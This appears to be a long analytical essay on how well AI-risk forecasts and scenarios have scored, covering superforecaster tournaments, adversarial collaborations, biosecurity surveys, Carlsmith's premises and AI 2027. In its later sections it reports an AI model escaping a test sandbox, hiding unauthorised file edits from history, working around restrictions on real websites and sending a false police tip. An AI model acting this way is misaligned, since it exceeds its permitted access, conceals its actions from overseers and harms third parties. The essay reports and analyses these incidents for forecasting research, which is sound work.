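Epoch AI's review also gives an example of two well-informed people whose disagreement about when AGI will arrive could not be settled by benchmark scores. Eli Lifland, who gave Carlsmith's argument 30%, had a median date for AGI of around 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. They disagree about how much a benchmark score shows about ability outside the benchmark, so both could forecast the same scores and be equally accurate.

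### The record in 2026

Later tallies again found that superforecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, but not by much, since what they predicted for the next six months usually happened within six to 18 months. Many readers had dismissed Todd's March 2025 argument for a significant chance of AGI by 2030 as hype, but he found that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

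This is fairly strong evidence about whom to ask how fast AI will improve over the next year, but weak evidence about catastrophe. The predictions were about speed, and the 18 months were a single period of fast progress, in which people who expected fast progress were bound to look good. Company leaders who want to attract investors would also make bold predictions even in a slow period.

Superforecasters also disagree about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. On one test of very hard programming problems, a quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected AI systems to score at least 60% by 2030, well above the median. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the Institute plans to find out which panelists were most accurate on questions like this and what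 those panelists believe about other topics. Because the panel answers new questions every few months, the surveys should eventually separate skill from luck better than 38 questions could.

AI forecasting systems could supply much longer records because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. They now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). But that accuracy may not extend to the probability they give for extinction. Alexander thinks the main open problem is how far their accuracy falls as questions become less ordinary, and his first example is conditional forecasts, which every premise after the first requires. The systems' training data also includes human arguments about extinction, so their answers might mostly reflect the opinions in that data. A long record on elections and prices would not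 show whether a system had weighed those opinions well.

### What the 2030 questions could settle

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The questions cover the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, American spending on computing research, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These measures come closer than benchmarks to testing whether AI systems bring real economic power.

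One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would therefore favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought a no was likely. People should agree on these ratios now, because in 2030 a superforecaster might treat a no as proof of good judgement. The question also relies on one person's opinion of what counts as AGI, and a yes would still be evidence about capability rather than catastrophe.

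The forecasts of extinction itself will be almost useless for scoring in 2030. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by then at 0.0001%. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio favoring that forecaster over someone who said 1% will be just 1.01.

The 2030 answers should be more useful for measuring the forecasters' skill. If the people who did well on the first 38 questions also do well on the next batch, then the first scores reflected a good deal of lasting skill, and their lack of correlation with risk forecasts will be stronger evidence that the two are unrelated. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, the first set was mostly luck, and the 2025 study could not have found a connection even if there was one. The Institute also wants to know whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on existential risk from everyone else.

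Accurate forecasters could turn out to be more worried about AI catastrophe even if worried people have no special insight into what AGI would do. Someone who expected rapid AI progress in 2022 would probably do well on the AI questions for 2030, and would probably also give a higher probability of extinction, because AGI would have more time to cause it. To test for such insight, researchers could compare forecasters who gave the same dates for AGI but different chances of extinction, and see which of them did better on questions about accidents, misuse and how governments responded.

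## Do people change their minds about the risk when intermediate questions are answered?

Accuracy scores measure how well people predicted an event, not whether the event changed anyone's forecast of catastrophe. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to look for events that would bring their forecasts closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change each side's mind. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the research in December 2025.

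### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. (A judge would need a million years to confirm the collapse, but the definition does exclude disasters from which humanity recovers.)

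The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The two tried to summarise each other's views, then looked for cruxes together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for forecasts of about an hour each.

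By the end, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, however, so whether their estimate rose or fell depends on which average one uses.

Some individuals moved much further, including a worried participant who went from 60% to 30%. Six people in the worried group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a better understanding of the historical evidence, specifically how often other species died out after humans arose. The news seems to have changed forecasts more than the arguments did, though there was no comparison group that went without the discussions over the same two months.

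Adversarial collaborations in other fields often end inconclusively too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap, because each group could list most of the other's best arguments. The one notable omission, which a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed, was that the sceptics didn't list the worried participants' argument that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Each side thus treated the outcome it expected as the default and the other as needing a chain of premises, much as Soares and Carlsmith had done.

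### Which answers would narrow the gap?

VOI measures how much one person expects to learn from an answer. To find questions that would reduce a disagreement, the organisers used the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much closer together an answer should bring two forecasters on average. A simple version in percentage points is

VOD = current gap − [P(c) × gap if c + P(not c) × gap if not c]

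The forecasters usually disagree about P(c) as well, so the calculation needs a compromise between their figures. In this invented example, the worried forecaster puts the chance of a yes at 50% and the sceptic puts it at 20%, so the compromise is 35%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.2% | 19.8 |
| If the answer is yes | 25% | 0.6% | 24.4 |
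| If the answer is no | 15% | 0.1% | 14.9 |

The average gap after the answer is 35% of 24.4 plus 65% of 14.9, or 18.2 points. The VOD is therefore 1.6 points, about 8% of the current gap. The two forecasters would move closer only after a no. A yes would widen the gap, because the worried forecaster's estimate would rise by 5 points and the sceptic's by less than half a point.

If both had put the chance of a yes at 35%, with their forecasts conditional on each answer unchanged, the VOD would be exactly zero. This follows from conservation of expected evidence: each person's forecast today has to equal the average of their forecasts after each answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is. If two people agree on those likelihoods, the answer can't shrink the gap between them on average.

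A shortcut works as long as the worried forecaster remains the more worried of the two. One forecaster's estimates after a yes and after a no differ by 10 points, and the other's differ by 0.5. Multiplying the sum of these differences by half the gap between the two forecasters' probabilities of a yes again gives 1.6 points (10.5 × 15%).

One of the strongest cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues identified for 2030 was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They paired sceptics with worried participants, and for the median pair, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points on average, or by about 5%. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would move them. A no would reassure the worried participants,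 since it would mean that AI had improved for years without developing these abilities.

The best questions for individuals weren't much stronger. At least half of each group had a question with a POM VOI of 5% to 10% or more. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might think an event is 20% likely, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. A question about that event would have a POM VOI of about 5% for them.

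This is partly because the sceptics' initial estimates of the risk were so low, which limits how far they can expect to move. The organisers also asked about one event at a time, so we don't know how people would respond if several happened together. Twenty questions that each close 5% of the gap would not close all of it, because their answers provide some of the same information.

The wording of the questions may have hidden some of the disagreement. If the event is that an AI resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture a system that holds out against a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a trivial incident that technically meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts are then about different events. When a real incident occurs, at least one of them can fairly say it wasn't what they had in mind.

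For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people would take a change of mind among trusted colleagues as a sign of surprising new information than because they simply want to conform. Using other people's judgement this way is sensible, but the question is a poor crux for a whole community, because if everyone waits for everyone else, the answer can stay no despite strong evidence.

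### A disagreement about dates and starting points

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by then AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future by 2450, while the median worried participant expected this by 2045.

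The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. So many of the sceptics thought AI could go very badly, but spread the risk over centuries. Questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to settle a disagreement about what will happen in the 2300s.

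They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The last disagreement doesn't fully explain the gap between their forecasts, because the medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%, when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100.

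The sceptics' forecasts started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group's started from the history of other animals, many of which died out when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried participants also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. One reader suggested that they relied on such arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. Evidence for or against a single premise would do little to settle this dispute, because it is about how far to trust arguments like Carlsmith's at all.

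### When the imagined event happens

All the figures in the adversarial collaboration, like those in the conditional-trees study, are people's predictions of how they would update. Testing these predictions requires a case where the event happened, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) comes close to providing one. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. When asked to suppose that AI would match the best team of experts on a test of solving problems in virus experiments by early 2026, the experts gave a median of 1.5%. The generalists' answers were similar.

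If a person would raise their risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched top virologists, their forecasts are consistent only if they give that result at most a 20% chance of happening by the date in question. Most participants did think it unlikely that soon, and expected it after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts' stated updates were accurate, their forecasts should then have risen fivefold.

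A later survey suggests that this didn't happen. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that, some time after August 2025, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar event in 2028. Their median forecast was 0.3%. The change in wording can't explain the low figure, because the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised it. A change in the people surveyed could explain it, although experts and generalists gave similar answers in the first study, which makes it less likely that the mix of professions was responsible.

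Several other explanations are possible. Some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result. People who expected such a result after 2030 may have imagined that if it came by 2026, there would be astonishing progress in everything, and then found that the test was just easier than they had thought. Or they may have assumed that AI companies and DNA suppliers would take precautions. In the July study, the experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but only 0.4% if there were also safeguards against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. The best way to decide between these explanations would be to ask the original 68 people the original question again.

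### Before and after a laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues surveyed the same forecasters twice. Between the surveys, the forecasters learned the result of a trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The trial randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The table shows the percentage of novices who completed all three core tasks, along with the median forecasts.

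| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast among the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

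It is harder to say whether the forecasters should have predicted this update. They also estimated the risk under different results from an imagined repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Their median was 0.3% if 5% of the group with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Someone who held all these views before the first trial, and expected a success rate of about 27%, should have started near 0.7% and ended near 0.3%. The actual median started lower and fell by only a third. The comparison is rough, because the imagined trial used newer models and the medians for different questions may not be consistent with each other. Still, as with o3's virology result, people seem to have changed their forecasts more in response to an imagined result than to a real one.

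The trial may not have caused the whole decrease, either. The forecasters also saw one another's predictions, which may be why the range of their answers became much narrower. The 15 people who had predicted the results best had the least to learn from them, yet their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, proportionally more than everyone else's.

The two biological indicators also gave conflicting evidence. An AI system had matched leading virologists on a problem-solving test, but access to AI didn't help novices in a laboratory trial. Someone who had raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% after the first result would have had good reason to lower it partway after the second. But the trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models that have appeared since. After seeing its result, the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with language models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and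 11% in a 2030 one. They may have overreacted to a single trial, and a repeat would help test that.

### The panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from summer 2025 about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Respondents answered on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

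According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. Because the same people answered both times, this is probably a real change of mind, though a modest one. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and slightly more of the rest went up than down.

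The two groups converged on how much AI will matter, which is a separate question from how dangerous it will be. Majorities of both groups (57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The next survey, in May and June, asked about catastrophe, which here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The middle column comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

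| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | No scenario specified | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | | 10% |

On these answers, learning that progress had been rapid would multiply the expert's forecast for 2050 by 2.5, a substantial update, but the chance of such a catastrophe by then would still be only 5%. In their written explanations, forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

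In 2025, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers pointed out the difference. Someone who sees a 60% chance that progress will be unmistakably rapid and a 40% chance that it will be unmistakably slow could reasonably answer 100%, because that is the most likely share of the vote. If we do treat 23% as a probability, the forecasts are fairly consistent. Rapid progress then contributes 0.23 percentage points of the 0.3% risk by 2030, which leaves a risk of about 0.1% if progress isn't rapid.

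In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The 2026 experts gave 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid, so their overall figure was probably lower than 12%. A lower figure would not show that experts have become less worried, because the 2026 panel is broader than the tournament's small group of AI experts, many of whom were already interested in existential risk. The medians also don't show whether any individual changed their mind.

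Wording can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents, particularly for small probabilities. In a survey that the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Since these two versions produced a 750,000-fold difference, a fivefold rise between two surveys can't be interpreted unless the questions have the same format.

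The Forecasting Research Institute now also asks AI systems for weekly forecasts of catastrophe, including what they would expect if AI progress were faster or slower. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) points out that such systems can answer many questions without tiring. They could also answer the same question before and after an event, which would cleanly test their conditional forecasts. But the panel changes whenever a newer model replaces an older one, just as it does when people drop out of a survey.

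### Early answers to the 2030 questions

Some of the 2030 questions in the conditional-trees study could resolve years early. One is whether AI systems will buy more than $1 million worth of goods in a year without human involvement. Neither group expected to learn much from the answer. If a yes and a no are equally likely, the question's POM VOI scores imply that an expert who puts the risk at 17% would move to about 13.5% or 20.5%, depending on the answer, while a superforecaster at 0.25% would move to about 0.24% or 0.26%.

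A serious accident seems more likely to change minds, but the experts and superforecasters in the 2026 panel can't expect one to bring them closer together on average, however much it alarms them, because they largely agree on how likely it is. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. They would do better to look for a question on which their forecasts differ, such as whether governments will respond well to the accident.

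Events can also fall just short of resolving a question. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic had already released them, so the Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order. A forecaster who cares whether governments will act in time should still treat the order as evidence.

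## How do published AI-risk arguments and scenarios score so far?

Carlsmith's premises have looser criteria than the panel's question about restricting a release, so scoring them in December 2026 takes some judgement. The table gives a reasonable reading of each premise's status.

| Premise | Status | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are feasible | Partly true | AI probably beats the best humans at hacking but can't yet replace a company's researchers |
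| Strong incentives | True | Agents that make and carry out plans earn billions of dollars a year |
| Alignment much harder | Not resolvable as worded | AI systems have worked around restrictions, but "much harder" has no threshold |
| Trillion-dollar damage | Open | The known incidents did very little damage |
| Humanity loses power | Open | Governments and companies can still withdraw AI systems |
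| The loss is an existential catastrophe | Not resolvable as worded | None, since the premise is partly about ethics |

### Has anyone built Carlsmith's systems?

Carlsmith defines APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems by three conditions. They must "outperform the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, hacking, and business, military or political strategy. They must also "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world. Those models must "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power" over people and the real-world environment.

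The first condition is probably met if hacking alone counts as "some set of tasks". *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old.

Mythos can also plan. When researchers told it to try to break out of a restricted environment, it combined four flaws to reach the internet and emailed one of the researchers. In another test, it found a way to edit files it wasn't allowed to change, then kept the changes out of the file history without being told to. That is some evidence of strategic awareness, since hiding a change is useful only if somebody might object to it.

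On a stricter reading, the systems would have to beat the best people at a wide enough range of tasks to bring real power. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that at some point in 2027 an AI company would do better with only AIs as researchers than with only the best human researchers. So even these forecasters, who expect very fast progress, didn't think the milestone had been reached by November 2026.

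A proposed question would leave the matter to Carlsmith, resolving the premise as true once he is 90% confident that it is. He knows best what he meant, but he now works at Anthropic, which makes some of the leading candidate systems. The question would also be about his opinion and only indirectly about the systems. Someone who gives the premise 65% could give this question as much as 72% (65/90), because a well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure will still be wrong a tenth of the time. *Long list of AI questions*, by Mathers, Leech and colleagues (2023), instead proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best judgement on questions that no published statistic can answer.

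The premise about incentives is easier to score. According to *AI probability trees*, which quotes Carlsmith's reasons for each number, his 20% doubt came mainly from the possibility that companies would do most tasks with collections of specialised programs that don't amount to an APS system. But customers are clearly willing to pay for planning. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by April 2026, about five times its rate the previous September.

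People still argue about this premise. In one online exchange, a critic mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. A defender pointed out that the premise is about strong incentives to build APS systems specifically, and put it at 90%, or perhaps 95%. The defender's remaining doubt was that a design that doesn't quite meet the APS definition might be more competitive by the time APS systems are feasible. Another participant offered to bet that the premise was already true if spending $1 billion a year counts as a strong incentive.

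If a judge counted both premises as true today, the log score would rank forecasters by the probability they gave to the pair. Soares gave it 85%, the superforecasters 72%, Lifland 58.5% and Carlsmith 52%. Soares, the most worried of the four, would rank just ahead of the superforecasters, the least worried, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 between them. Carlsmith's and Lifland's doubts about the premises can't improve their scores before the 2070 deadline. Dividing Carlsmith's original 5% by the 52% he gave the two premises would raise it to about 10%, roughly the level he had already reached in May 2022.

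### What the incidents are worth

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes. It did find strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal but not the purpose. For example, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it went round in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points.

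The incidents are now more serious. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

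These cases look more like specification gaming with real consequences than like power-seeking. A false tip doesn't give an AI money, access or protection from being shut down. The cases are still evidence about how hard alignment is, because Anthropic couldn't reliably make its systems respect a restriction. But a forecaster should have expected some incidents either way, because companies use these systems so widely. Suppose the chance of such incidents by now was 95% if alignment is much harder and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which would raise Carlsmith's 40% for the premise to 44%.

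What prompted the behaviour also matters. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that wouldn't seek power on any input from one that doesn't do so on the inputs it actually receives. For his premise to hold, only the second kind has to be hard to build. When Mythos broke out of its test environment, it was following instructions that few customers would give. Nobody asked it to hide its changes, so that behaviour is stronger evidence that it might misbehave in ordinary use.

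Strictly, the October incidents don't count toward the premise about damage, because it requires deployed APS systems that do the damage by seeking power, and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly qualifies as one. Even if the incidents did count, the damage was tiny. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the tip ended up marked as spam. If cleaning up after all the incidents had cost $10 million, that would be one hundred-thousandth of a trillion dollars.

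The premise covers the total damage from all such systems until 2070, so that distance is less reassuring than it looks. If yearly damage started at $10 million in 2026 and doubled every year, the total would pass a trillion dollars in 2042. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast the damage is growing, and can't learn that from a few incidents in one year.

The incidents could make the damage less likely. Carlsmith gave this premise 65% and not more partly because he expected plenty of warning shots first, and people might respond to them. Anthropic did respond, by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help slow the pace of AI development across the industry. But two months passed before anyone detected and reported the false tip. Carlsmith had expected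 ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before deployment, and the delay is a reason to expect testing to reveal somewhat fewer.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), presents its forecast as a story rather than a list of premises. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over coding and then AI research. In one of the two endings, companies race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other they slow down and people keep control. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their median dates were somewhat later.

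In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe a method of writing a detailed scenario in advance, waiting, and then checking whether events are roughly following it. If they are, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjust their forecasts to match. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

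| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, was 72% when the story came out, and it then rose by about a fifth of the predicted gain. In the story, the leading company's value reached $500 billion in two months. OpenAI took about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule.

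Combining these results takes some judgement. When Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, the overall pace was between 58% and 66%, and they settled on about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but they trusted this method less because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They also had to choose which forecast to grade for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a path from their original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph they had shared, which contained an error. Readers could fairly grade them on the graph, since that was the forecast they were given.

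In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so AI takes over all coding in December 2027 and reaches superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

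By the middle of 2026, the team had raised its estimate of the pace to roughly 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may be due to their dropping some older predictions, including the disappointing benchmark scores from mid-2025. They also noted that parts of the story hadn't happened. For instance, China hadn't merged its AI projects into a national effort, and American companies' security was weaker than OpenBrain's.

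A much more dramatic result came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland and colleagues, this implies that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the story reaches five months later. But this is one measure at one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues wrote their post quickly and acknowledge that it may contain modelling errors.

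FutureSearch, which had contributed to the original timeline forecasts, did its own review in April 2026. It warned that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they were, so it listed parallels between the story and real events instead. In the story, OpenBrain's AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic's researchers gave much the same explanation for Mythos's hacking abilities. The story also has the government sidelining people sympathetic to AI safety in 2027. In February 2026, the American defence secretary declared Anthropic, a company that puts safety first, a supply chain risk, though a judge blocked the designation.

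Such parallels are striking but hard to weigh. A long story about AI companies and governments contains hundreds of details to match, and reviewers who look for resemblances will find some, especially if they count events that came a year early or happened to a company instead of an individual. FutureSearch mentioned one clear miss, the small part China had played so far. Its reviewer moved the forecast for AI that can outperform the best engineers at coding by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

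### Why nobody can give the story a log score

We can calculate a pace without probabilities, but a proper scoring rule needs a probability for each outcome. If we treat every detail of the story as certain, its log score fell to minus infinity when SWE-bench scores fell short of 85%. If we treat the story as only the most likely path, it gives us no probabilities to score. Suppose two people both expected OpenAI's revenue to be $18 billion, but one was 80% sure it would be within $3 billion of that and the other only 20% sure. They could have written the same story, but if revenue fell within that range, their log scores would be −0.22 and −1.61.

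Pace is also a forgiving measure, because it assumes events are following the predicted path and measures only their speed. Almost any growth in the predicted direction gives a positive number, so the scenario fails only if the graders decide that events have left the path. People who wrote the scenario have done most of the grading so far, but they also publish probabilities, which anyone can score. In August 2026, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's researchers before 2029.

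Events that happen on schedule are even weaker evidence about the scenario's ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a hopeful ending and a catastrophic one that branch from roughly the same premises and share every event until late 2027. Whatever has happened by December 2026 therefore fits both equally well, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Someone who thought the two endings equally likely in April 2025 would still have no reason to think either more likely, even if every shared event had happened on time.

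Evidence about alignment could show which of the story's endings is more likely, but the story's claims about alignment are the hardest to grade. One reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected that benchmarks and revenue are scored carefully, while nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. That may be too pessimistic, since incidents like those in October provide some evidence before then. But the objection holds for the most important case, an AI that behaves well until it no longer needs to.

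*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it judges three to be on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

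The figures in Todd's argument for AGI by 2030 were too low. But he also predicted that four causes of AI progress, such as giving models more time to think, would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

### The Olympiad forecast

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the contests, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

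In July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-level result on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access. Christiano later confirmed that the forecast resolved as yes.

If we take Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, the likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2, in his favour. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Christiano had agreed in advance to award him one "bit" of credit, since log₂ 2 = 1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he had given a higher probability to an outcome both thought unlikely.

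The size of Yudkowsky's win depends a good deal on which of Christiano's numbers one uses, and the two may not have been forecasting the same event. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. In a later note on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he would probably have given 10% if the AI had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems. The ratio would then have been 1.6. Earlier in the conversation, before he looked at actual problems and medal thresholds, he had said less than 4%, which would have made the ratio more than 4.

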